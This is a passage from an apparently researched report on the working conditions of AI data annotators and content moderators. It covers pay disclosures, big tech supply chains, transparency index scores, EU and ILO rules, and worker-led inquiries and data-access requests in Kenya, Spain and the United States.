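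Privacy can conflict with credit. The AMPLIFAI radiologists probably benefit from being named on a paper, and the published outlines do not show who drew each one. Someone who labels abuse may prefer to stay anonymous, or may want the work on their CV. The simplest solution is to ask each annotator whether they want credit, and to name those who do without linking them to their labels.

### When the record shows low pay

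Koch and colleagues published their annotators' daily rates because they think readers should know about the conditions behind a dataset. The rates followed an institution's standard pay for short-term consultants in each country. They were about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya.

Each annotator labelled 3,200 comments in roughly 10 to 12 hours, or one every 11 to 14 seconds. Assuming an eight-hour day, the Indian annotators earned about 55 cents an hour, or around $6 for the whole job. This hourly rate is less than half that of the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI. It is so low that it could be a mistake in the paper, although the conversion from rupees to dollars is consistent.

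Publishing these rates did not help the nine people who had already done the work. The audits also do not show that disclosure helps later annotators, because they measured what researchers wrote and not how researchers treated annotators. The share of tasks with reported pay could rise from 37% to 63% without any annotator earning more.

Still, a reviewer can question low pay if a paper reports that annotators received $4.40 a day, but not if it says only that they received "standard rates." Funders and conferences could also set a minimum wage for annotation, but they would need records of pay and hours to enforce it.

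The reliability of these records depends on who writes them. The dataset builder fills in all the forms described here, and usually also sets the pay. Annotators know better how long the work took and whether anyone answered questions about the instructions. Researchers could let them correct the draft before publishing it.

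## What AI companies and the law disclose about data suppliers

Researchers who publish a dataset normally know who labelled it, even if they leave that out of the paper. A large AI company may get its labels from a dozen or more outside suppliers, and it rarely names them. In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, tried to work out which firms supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

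Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reports that SOMO used news reports, trade union statements and company publications to identify at least 30 data suppliers, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Amazon had 18 suppliers, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* lists Scale AI, Appen, OneForma and Toloka among Amazon's suppliers.

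These counts are minimums, and they are weak evidence that Amazon uses more suppliers than Google does, because a supplier is easier to find if it advertises its clients or if its workers have gone to the press. Some of the links are also uncertain. Scale AI, for example, did not confirm to SOMO that it works for Amazon. A list of suppliers also does not show how many people did the work, where they live, or which AI model they helped to train.

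Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used. Google and Amazon also gave written answers to Stanford University researchers that year. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declines to name its sources of human-made data "for safety and security reasons". In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon explains what it uses human feedback for but does not say who provides it.

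### From Google to a rater in the United States

One of the better-documented supply chains runs from Google through Appen, an Australian company, to workers in the United States who helped train the model now called Gemini. Silva reports that these workers won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its contractors.

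In 2024, Google announced it was ending the contract. Appen, which got about 30% of its revenue from Google, responded by cutting $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. Nobody has published the number of raters who lost work, because Appen treated them as independent contributors instead of staff.

Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to "new suppliers". No published document links this decision to the raters' 45% raise in hourly pay, though the timing and size of the raise make it reasonable to suspect that it contributed.

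The supply chain is harder to trace after that. In September 2025, news reports said that another supplier, GlobalLogic, had fired people working on Gemini who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. It is unclear whether GlobalLogic took over Appen's work. A publication by the American union CWA features a man who rates Google search results through a third supplier, Telus. Outsiders know about these links mainly from unions, journalists and suppliers' own accounts.

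Workers often know little about the companies above them in the supply chain. Brookings cites an investigation that found Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know Scale AI owned it. Workers who don't know who owns the platform will struggle to complain to the client.

Clients have a lot of influence over suppliers. Silva found cases where a single client provided 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue. Ahmad (2026) argues in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* that companies organise work this way deliberately. Whatever the motive, a client that can demand lower prices could also demand a minimum wage for annotators and pay the supplier enough to cover it.

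### How companies score on data labour

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what AI developers disclose about their most important models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | Indicators on data labour |
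|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 7 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 7 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 3 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the seven original indicators, which covered whether people had made any of the data, who employed them, where they were, what they earned, what instructions they followed, what protections they had, and which outside firms took part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2024) reported that secrecy about data labour was still widespread, although the average score had risen by 21 points.

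*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall in scores from 58 to 41. The two figures are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged and many of the others had become stricter. However, other changes also suggest growing secrecy. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data.

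The 2025 edition groups its three labour indicators with nine others under "data acquisition". The average score in this group was 31%, but this is a poor measure of labour disclosure because most of the indicators cover other things. Google scored 33% by earning four of the 12 points, for its web crawler, its privacy notices and its use of AI-generated data. Amazon scored 17%, and neither company earned any of the three labour points. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero in the whole group, so at least five of the 13 companies disclosed nothing adequate about the people who made their data.

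IBM earned all 12 points, which suggests that disclosure is possible. But IBM mainly sells AI to other businesses, which want assurances about how it built its models. IBM also estimated that one of its small models cost only $10 million. Google probably has more annotators to account for and more competitors interested in its methods.

To score on the most important of the three labour indicators, a company must state what its workers earn, name any country where at least a quarter of them are based, and describe their protections. A company that publishes wages but not the countries scores nothing, although wages had their own point in earlier editions.

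A company can also earn this point by admitting that it does not know how its data workers are treated. This rewards honesty, but a point is therefore not evidence of good conditions. The researchers' example of an adequate answer includes an invented supplier that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, which is less than Sama's junior labellers earned on the OpenAI project.

Companies' own documents tend to be vaguer still. On its page about training data, Meta writes that labels might show "human ratings", among other things. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* states that testing "may include automated and human evaluation" and that experts tried to provoke dangerous behaviour from the model Nova Premier. This is slightly more useful than Meta's description because it links one kind of human work to a particular model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 goes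 further and lists the kinds of task that outside workers did. Readers could not work out what a rater earned from any of these descriptions.

### What the law requires

Three recent international measures could affect data workers, but only one requires AI developers to publish anything about their data.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Data workers covered | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
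| EU AI Act, public summary of training content | In force, with penalties possible since August 2, 2026 | None directly, because it concerns the data | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws were due on December 2, but some countries were late | People in the EU who work through a platform | National authorities and courts |
| Convention 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) | Adopted on June 12, binding only on countries that ratify it | Platform workers, whether employed or self-employed | Governments that ratify it |

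The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The official form covers public and private datasets, web crawling, users' data and AI-generated data, but not annotators' employer, country or pay.

A developer can still mention annotators voluntarily. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Image describes one dataset as "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". This confirms that outside suppliers took part, but not how many.

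The summaries can be vague even about the data they are supposed to cover. In *Nova 2 Lite*, the AI Accountability Lab gave Amazon's summary for that model a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, partly because the summary had no explicit list of large public datasets. So adding a question about annotators would achieve little unless the AI Office insisted on specific answers.

The Platform Work Directive helps workers more directly. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee. The platform must then prove otherwise, and authorities can apply the presumption on their own initiative, as Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains.

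If a platform times every task an annotator in Spain does and can suspend accounts automatically, this might indicate that the annotator is an employee. The platform could answer that its workers choose when and how much they work, as Scale AI told SOMO about Remotasks. Under the directive, the platform would have to prove that the annotator was genuinely self-employed. A human would also have to make or review decisions that greatly affect working conditions, which could help people whom an algorithm had wrongly suspended.

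The result could depend on the country because, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves member states to define them. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements* notes that people hired through intermediaries must have the same protection as other platform workers, which matters for long subcontracting chains like the one Casilli described.

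*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reports that progress on national laws had been slow by August 2026. The Czech government had published a draft but expected its main provisions to take effect in January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany's government was still drafting its law in May. *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (Angene, 2026) reports that in October the federal council wanted the law to require direct employment of food delivery workers. CMS's undated article *From gig to guarantee* says that Hungary had taken no steps. Digital Policy Alert lists the directive as "implemented" on December 2, but that entry records the deadline and does not show that all 27 countries met it.

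The ILO convention is much broader, covering pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the classification of workers. Governments, employers and unions adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), the convention applies regardless of employment status, so a platform cannot avoid it simply by calling annotators self-employed. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities the convention addresses.

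Workers can benefit from the convention only after their country ratifies it and puts it into national law. The convention may also do little for the office staff of annotation companies such as Sama, because they do not find their work through a platform. They depend on ordinary labour law, and AFP (2025) reported that Kenya had no law specifically on data annotation.

Older laws require large companies to publish statements about their efforts against forced labour in their supply chains, which is a different problem from low piece rates. Google's modern slavery statement for 2025 was its tenth. Norway's law also covers decent working conditions, but the statement listed in Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* is for its Norwegian subsidiary. Silva hopes that an EU directive on companies' responsibility for their supply chains will do more, although lawmakers have recently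 weakened it.

### Which secrets need protecting

AI companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Google told the index researchers that details about training data could help attackers manipulate it. Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 indicators by saying that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive advantages. An attacker who knew a supplier's name might try to get hired there, and full instructions to annotators could reveal what a developer plans to improve next.

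Suppliers can also expose a client's plans to its competitors. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google soon cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy and data. Google had provided about $150 million of Scale AI's revenue. A month later, Scale AI cut 14% of its workforce, affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Google's concern was reasonable, but a competitor could learn far more from inside the supplier than anyone could from the supplier's name.

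The case for secrecy is much weaker for facts that reveal almost nothing about how a model works:

- the lowest hourly rate that any annotator receives
- the countries where most annotators work
- how annotators can complain, and who decides the outcome

Anthropic has already published a minimum pay rate for data workers, which AFP reports is $16 an hour. AFP also reports that the company uses Surge AI as a supplier. A competitor probably could not use the pay figure to copy Claude. Companies could still have a commercial reason for secrecy unrelated to security, because publishing a minimum could cost them money by giving workers who earn less a reason to demand more.

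A list of countries might hint at which languages a developer is working on, but the index covers only countries with at least a quarter of the workers. Publishing complaint procedures carries even less risk and could expose unfair terms. In 2024, Intercept Brasil reported that one platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

It is harder to make the case for disclosing suppliers' names, but KnowTheChain's *ICT Benchmark Company Scorecard 2025* (2025) records that Amazon already publishes a partial list of its direct suppliers. The benchmark compares technology companies' efforts against forced labour, and Amazon ranked tenth of 45 with a score of only 27 out of 100. The comparison is imperfect because electronics suppliers are less likely than annotation companies to handle confidential training data, but a company that publishes some suppliers' names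 needs a specific reason to withhold others.

Confidentiality clauses are not a complete excuse either. The index researchers generally award a point if a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure, but Google and Amazon did not give that explanation for any of the three labour indicators. The two companies could also negotiate future contracts that allow them to publish pay and locations. GIZ has called for rules on supply chain transparency, partly because non-disclosure agreements stop workers from reporting harm.

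### Whether voluntary standards change anything

When Stanford's researchers asked about pay and protections, Google answered by describing its sourcing guidelines. It had developed them with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies and researchers. The guidelines recommend five steps:

- choose a suitable way of paying workers and pay them all above the local living wage
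- run a trial before starting a project
- find workers suited to the task
- give them tested instructions or training
- set up clear ways for them to communicate with the project team

Google said it had tried the guidelines on a few projects and then extended them to the wider organisation. That is evidence of a change in policy, but Google gave no figures for pay before and after. Silva also cites a 2025 report by Equal Times on Scale AI workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division. The workers said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave. The guidelines may not have covered that project, or the supplier may have ignored them, but Google's answer contains too little detail to tell.

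Amazon referred SOMO to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to provide safe conditions and treat workers with respect. Its cloud service also recommends annotation companies to customers. According to Silva, Amazon checks these companies' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but there is no indication that it checks labour conditions. Amazon could easily add a question about pay to these checks.

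Outside ratings provide somewhat better evidence. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores companies out of ten after interviewing managers and workers. It had assessed four of SOMO's 30 suppliers, too few to judge the rest, and all four scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected workers' freedom to organise, and none guaranteed a living wage.

Some suppliers have changed their policies. Appen told SOMO it had introduced new rates so that everyone would earn at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said it also had safeguards to ensure this, but called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas". Fairwork (2025), a report on Sama, lists changes the company made. Sama's ethical branding gave it a commercial reason to cooperate, but it still lost its contract with Meta the following year.

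Appen's American raters won a rise of $4.50 an hour by organising, the clearest recorded pay rise in any of these cases. They could campaign for it because they knew their work was for Google.

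## Data workers who document their own working conditions

Companies publish little about their annotators, but the annotators can describe their own working conditions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began in 2023, data workers are paid to research their own workplaces. Most of its organisers work at the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Weizenbaum Institute or the Technical University of Berlin. They took the idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 wrote 100 questions for French workers about their working conditions.

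In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli traces the project to earlier fieldwork with annotators in Buenos Aires and Bulgaria. Those interviews had helped Miceli's career but not improved the workers' conditions. In the new project, the workers would do the research.

### Workers as paid researchers

Miceli, Dinika and colleagues recruited 25 data workers from ten countries between 2023 and 2025, as they describe in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Participants had to work on a platform or for an outsourcing company and have some involvement in organising colleagues. The team found many of them through existing contacts and interviewed candidates before recruiting them. Each inquiry took 50 to 70 hours over two to four months, and the Data Workers' Inquiry promises on its website to pay for every hour.

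The workers chose their own questions, methods and formats, and produced reports, comics, podcasts and films. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, the Venezuelan who joined Appen while at college, made an animated video about unpaid time and irregular hours. Alexis Chávez, also in Venezuela, wrote about earning Amazon gift cards on Mechanical Turk and having to swap them for usable money.

The organisers trained the workers in research methods and brought in illustrators, translators and copy editors. Some of the first researchers wanted more direction and were frustrated when the organisers kept telling them to decide for themselves. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Rethinking the inquiry*, the organisers later suggested interview questions and guided the writing. This probably made the work easier, but it also gave the organisers more influence over the results.

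Workers could use their full names, pseudonyms or no name. Before publication, local lawyers checked each piece for anything that might expose its author to legal action. Miceli also brought in a trauma therapist after realising that the research was retraumatising some people, and regrets not doing so earlier.

A legal review gives authors a good reason to have evidence before they accuse a named company, but it does not independently verify everything they write. Recruiting people who already organise their colleagues also affects the findings. These people know how to handle the risks and hear about many other people's problems, but they are probably more critical of their employers than the average annotator.

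### Apple's outsourced annotators in Spain

One of the newest inquiries, Data Workers' Inquiry's *This is Capitalism* (2026), is by Luciana, who has labelled language data for several years at an international outsourcing company that works for Apple. Her report draws on her own experience and interviews with colleagues.

Luciana describes monotonous work that often seems pointless, and productivity targets that nobody can meet. She accuses her employer of illegally basing pay on the language market people work on. She blames vague laws and weak enforcement, and says Apple makes outsourcing companies compete to offer the lowest price. Her colleagues have responded by refusing work, protesting individually, going to court and joining unions. She asks the public and politicians to support them.

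The claim about language is the easiest to check. If two annotators did the same task for different language markets, their contracts and payslips would show whether one earned more. A court would have to decide whether the difference was illegal, because the employer might argue that speakers of one language were harder to find.

Other outsourced workers in Spain have made the same complaint. Telus, a Canadian company, laid off 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta in Barcelona. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. Their claims make Luciana's account more plausible, though they are also allegations and involve a different client.

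An annotator is much less able to know what Apple pays or how it negotiates. Luciana can see a target rise, but her employer might have raised it to increase its own profit. Only the contracts and bids would settle this. Suppliers can lose Apple's work. In October 2026 TransPerfect cut 266 of its 1,054 jobs in Spain after losing an Apple contract to train AI, according to Economía Digital's *TransPerfect ejecuta un ERE para 266 trabajadores tras perder el contrato* (2026). No evidence connects these cuts with Luciana's report.

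### Mapping the industry in Africa

The African Content Moderators Union worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss organisation that helps people use their data rights, on a seven-month project that ended in March 2025. Five union leaders met researchers online every week and co-authored the paper about the project, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*.

The union leaders knew which companies did data work, which had changed their names and which called the work something else. The team combined this with information from company websites and identified 17 firms. Six had their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe and two in Asia. Ten were operating in Africa, and together they covered 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

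The map is a useful guide to where to look, but its details are unreliable. The 410,000 employees listed for Teleperformance Nigeria and the 82,000 for Majorel Kenya are probably the parent companies' worldwide totals. The team found clients for only seven firms, and these clients include a bank, a supermarket chain and a car parts manufacturer. Outsourcing companies sell many services, so a bank on a client list may never have ordered data work.

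The union also sent its network an online questionnaire, and 81 people replied. Every question was optional, so the totals vary.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Current work | 67 of 81 were unemployed |
| Type of work | 78 of 81 were content moderators, and 18 of those also labelled data |
| Location | 62 of 66 were in Kenya |
| Employer | 48 of 68 had worked for Sama |
| Contract | 15 of 63 had contracts of under three months, and 7 had none |
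| Hours | 27 of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 actually worked that long |
| Speaking up | 52 of 63 feared reprisals |

The paper calls poor conditions "consistent across companies and countries", but the sample is too narrow to support this. Only four people gave a location outside Kenya, and 14 of the 15 shortest contracts were at Sama. The answers come mostly from former Facebook moderators in Nairobi, many of whom had lost their jobs in the same round of cuts. The questionnaire covered employment history, contracts and problems, so people had little opportunity to mention anything they liked about the work.

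The paper also slightly undercounts low-paid respondents. It reports that 42 of 58 (72%) earned $500 a month or less, but this leaves out the five who earned under $100. The correct figure is 47 (81%).

### Requesting records from an employer

Documents make workers' memories of pay and hours more convincing. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes a second project with the union, in which the researchers helped five former workers request their records under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. Three had worked for Teleperformance in Kenya. The other two were based in Nigeria and had contracts with Sama's Kenyan company.

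The requests took from November 2024 to March 2025 and had six steps:

1. Each worker searched the former employer's website for its privacy policy and the person responsible for data protection.
2. The workers wrote down how the procedure worked and made tutorials for others.
3. Each worker listed the data they knew the company had collected, such as performance scores.
4. With help from PersonalData.IO, the workers first asked whether the company held data about them, then sent a detailed list of what they wanted.
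5. When a reply was incomplete, they sent up to three further requests.
6. A sociologist went through the files with each worker separately. The workers chose which documents to share, and the group compared them.

Sama let people email its data protection officer. Teleperformance made them use an online form with fixed options, and it replied from an address that did not accept responses. It sent one worker a broken link to a new form.

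| Worker | What came back | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperformance 1 | Appointment letter, data retention policy, data collection form | Usable payslips, job description |
| Teleperformance 2 | Data retention policy, data collection form | Contract, usable payslips |
| Teleperformance 3 | Contract, offer letter, data collection form | Usable payslips, job description |
| Sama 1 | Contract, non-disclosure agreement, background checks | All payslips, a performance rating |
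| Sama 2 | Contract, non-disclosure agreement, training records, salary review | Some types of record that the other Sama worker received |

Teleperformance did send all three workers a link to their payslips. Two could no longer log in, and the third could not download them.

### Why a European law could apply in Kenya

The GDPR covers personal data that a company handles in connection with the activities of an office in the EU, even if the work takes place elsewhere. It applies regardless of the nationality or location of the person the data is about. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands.

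Tighanimine and colleagues argue that the law also applies whenever personal data flows into or out of the EU. That is broader than the regulation's wording. A safer argument is that the European office helps manage the data. This is easier to argue about a company run from Paris than about one run from San Francisco.

Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, then sent some records after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. These replies do not settle which law applies, because a company may answer simply to avoid a dispute. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives people access to their data, so future requests could cite both Kenyan and European law.

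Regulators may soon have to decide how fully such companies must answer requests for data. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over its platform Outlier, partly for failing to answer such requests. This comes from *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary written by ChatGPT. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) reports similar accusations that Outlier underpaid workers, tracked them and passed on their data without consent.

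### What the contracts contained

The recovered documents support several claims moderators had been making for years. Two of the Teleperformance workers were officially customer service representatives, although both moderated content. One of them had expected only to translate text. A Sama document about the scope of the job did not contain the words "content moderation" or mention disturbing material. In it, Sama asked the worker to "assist our community" and monitor "reports of abuse on the site".

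The Teleperformance contracts set a working week of 45 to 48 hours, and managers could demand more. Basic pay was 30,000 shillings a month for one worker and 36,000 for another, while both Sama workers received 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% for meeting targets, but the targets were not in the contracts. One Sama worker received a performance rating of zero and a raise of 1,400 shillings in the same review.

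Sama's non-disclosure agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, which could include hours and performance standards. Workers had to keep this information secret for five years after the job ended, and Sama could ask a court to stop them from speaking. One worker's copy was missing the page with these two clauses, and Sama supplied it only after another request. The omission may have been a scanning error, but the worker could not have understood the agreement without that page.

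Some of Tighanimine and colleagues' interpretations go beyond what their documents can prove. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a week and then for three months, and they interpret this as a way of making the worker feel disposable. But Sama may have been waiting to hear whether its client would continue the project. The effect on the worker would have been much the same, but only internal messages could show Sama's motive.

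### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a 2025 study by the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median worker earned $15 an hour and had 29 hours of paid work a week. CWA calculates that this comes to $22,620 a year, assuming 52 weeks of work.

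Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with median hourly pay and hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce that worker's hourly pay to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76.

23% had health insurance through their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance. The median of 29 hours a week may help explain the low rate of employer insurance, because large American employers generally have to offer it only to people who work at least 30 hours a week. The survey does not show whether employers kept hours below that threshold on purpose.

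Respondents also doubted the quality of the data they produced. According to the study, 87% regularly received tasks they had too little training for. More than half of those given a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. These problems should concern clients, including those who are indifferent to workers' pay.

The executive summary gives the sample size but does not explain how the organisations recruited respondents. Workers who are familiar with a union or have a complaint are generally more likely to answer a union's survey. The percentages are therefore a better description of these 160 people than of American data workers in general.

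The study argues that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison is reasonable for unpaid waiting, insecurity and lack of training, but much less so for pay. The American workers' median wage was about ten times what Sama's junior labellers took home on the OpenAI project, a far larger gap than the difference in living costs.

### How far to trust workers' accounts

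Often only the company and the workers know what the job involves. An outside researcher reading "customer service representative" on a contract would not guess that the person watched violent videos. Miceli and Dinika's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes a woman whose non-disclosure agreement stopped her from explaining the job even to her psychotherapist. She could say only that she worked for a call centre. A survey written by people unfamiliar with the work would be unlikely to ask whether workers can discuss their job in therapy.

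Workers' accounts are less independent of one another than they seem. The same five union leaders helped write both African papers, and at least four of them also produced pieces for the Data Workers' Inquiry. When these sources agree, they may reflect the experience of the same small group. Unions and campaigners also choose which problems to study, though companies are similarly selective when they publish figures about their own social benefits.

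Some claims need less trust because a document can confirm them.

| Claim | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low basic pay | Contracts and payslips | Whether colleagues earned the same |
| A misleading job title | Contract, offer letter and advert | What the recruiter said aloud |
| Unpaid overtime | Attendance records and payslips | Work done while logged out |
| Lower pay for some languages | Payslips from people doing the same task | Whether the difference was legal |
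| Pressure from the client | The contract between client and supplier | Informal demands |
| Dismissal for complaining | Internal messages and a court's findings | Motives that nobody wrote down |

Court papers need careful reading because they can include one side's unproven claims as well as judgments, which record what the court accepted. Even an accurate document can be incomplete, since a contract for 45 hours, for example, doesn't show whether anyone worked longer.

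Former workers may have little time to collect evidence. Teleperformance told one of them that it deletes attendance, performance review and training records 12 or 20 months after deactivating someone's account, though it keeps some employment data for five years. Attendance records are the best evidence of unpaid overtime, so it helps to request them before leaving. If 50 current employees requested theirs together, the records could test the questionnaire's findings on hours much better than another 81 replies from memory.

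### What happened after publication

Some inquiries led to practical help. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator, found that a group of dismissed Sama workers, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi without their pay. The project's organisers helped raise money, and Ranta got eleven of the women home. The organisers also supported workers at Telus in Germany who founded a works council, and helped arrange for data workers to testify at the European Parliament. Miceli admits that the project could not change most workers' conditions.

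In Kenya, the organisers helped launch the Data Labelers Association. Its leader, Joan Kinyua, had lost her income overnight when a company deleted her profile, according to EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think*. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography, then worked a second job posing as a chatbot in sexual conversations. Asia wrote about the chatbot work for the Inquiry.

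The association wants higher pay, better mental health care, fairer contracts and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes one of its largest events, held in Nairobi in February 2026 to sign up members and help them tell their stories. The association has given data labellers a public voice, but there is no clear evidence that it has yet won a pay rise or changed a company's contracts.

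Outside researchers who negotiated with Sama got more specific promises. Sama at first met none of the standards of Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions. It then made 24 policy changes, including a commitment to one-year contracts where possible, and its score rose to five out of ten in 2023. The score fell to three in the next evaluation, so either the improvements were incomplete or some did not last.

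Several workers say they lost their jobs for speaking up. James Oyange, one of the five union leaders, lost his job moderating TikTok at Majorel while campaigning for better conditions. Sonia Kgomo and Kauna Malgwi, two of the other leaders, lost their jobs at Sama and also blame retaliation. The timing of their dismissals is weaker evidence of retaliation than in Oyange's case, because Sama was closing its whole moderation project and also dismissed people who had not campaigned.

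The Barcelona layoffs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Telus said it cut the jobs because its contract with Meta had ended, and the main unions accepted the redundancy terms. A smaller union, FIST, has sued both companies, claiming that the layoffs were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. In November 2026 the Catalan court paused its ruling while it sought the contract between Meta and the subcontractor, according to Barna News' *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts* (2026). The contract could help show whether Meta had an ordinary commercial reason to leave, but a worker could not expect to get it through a request for personal data.
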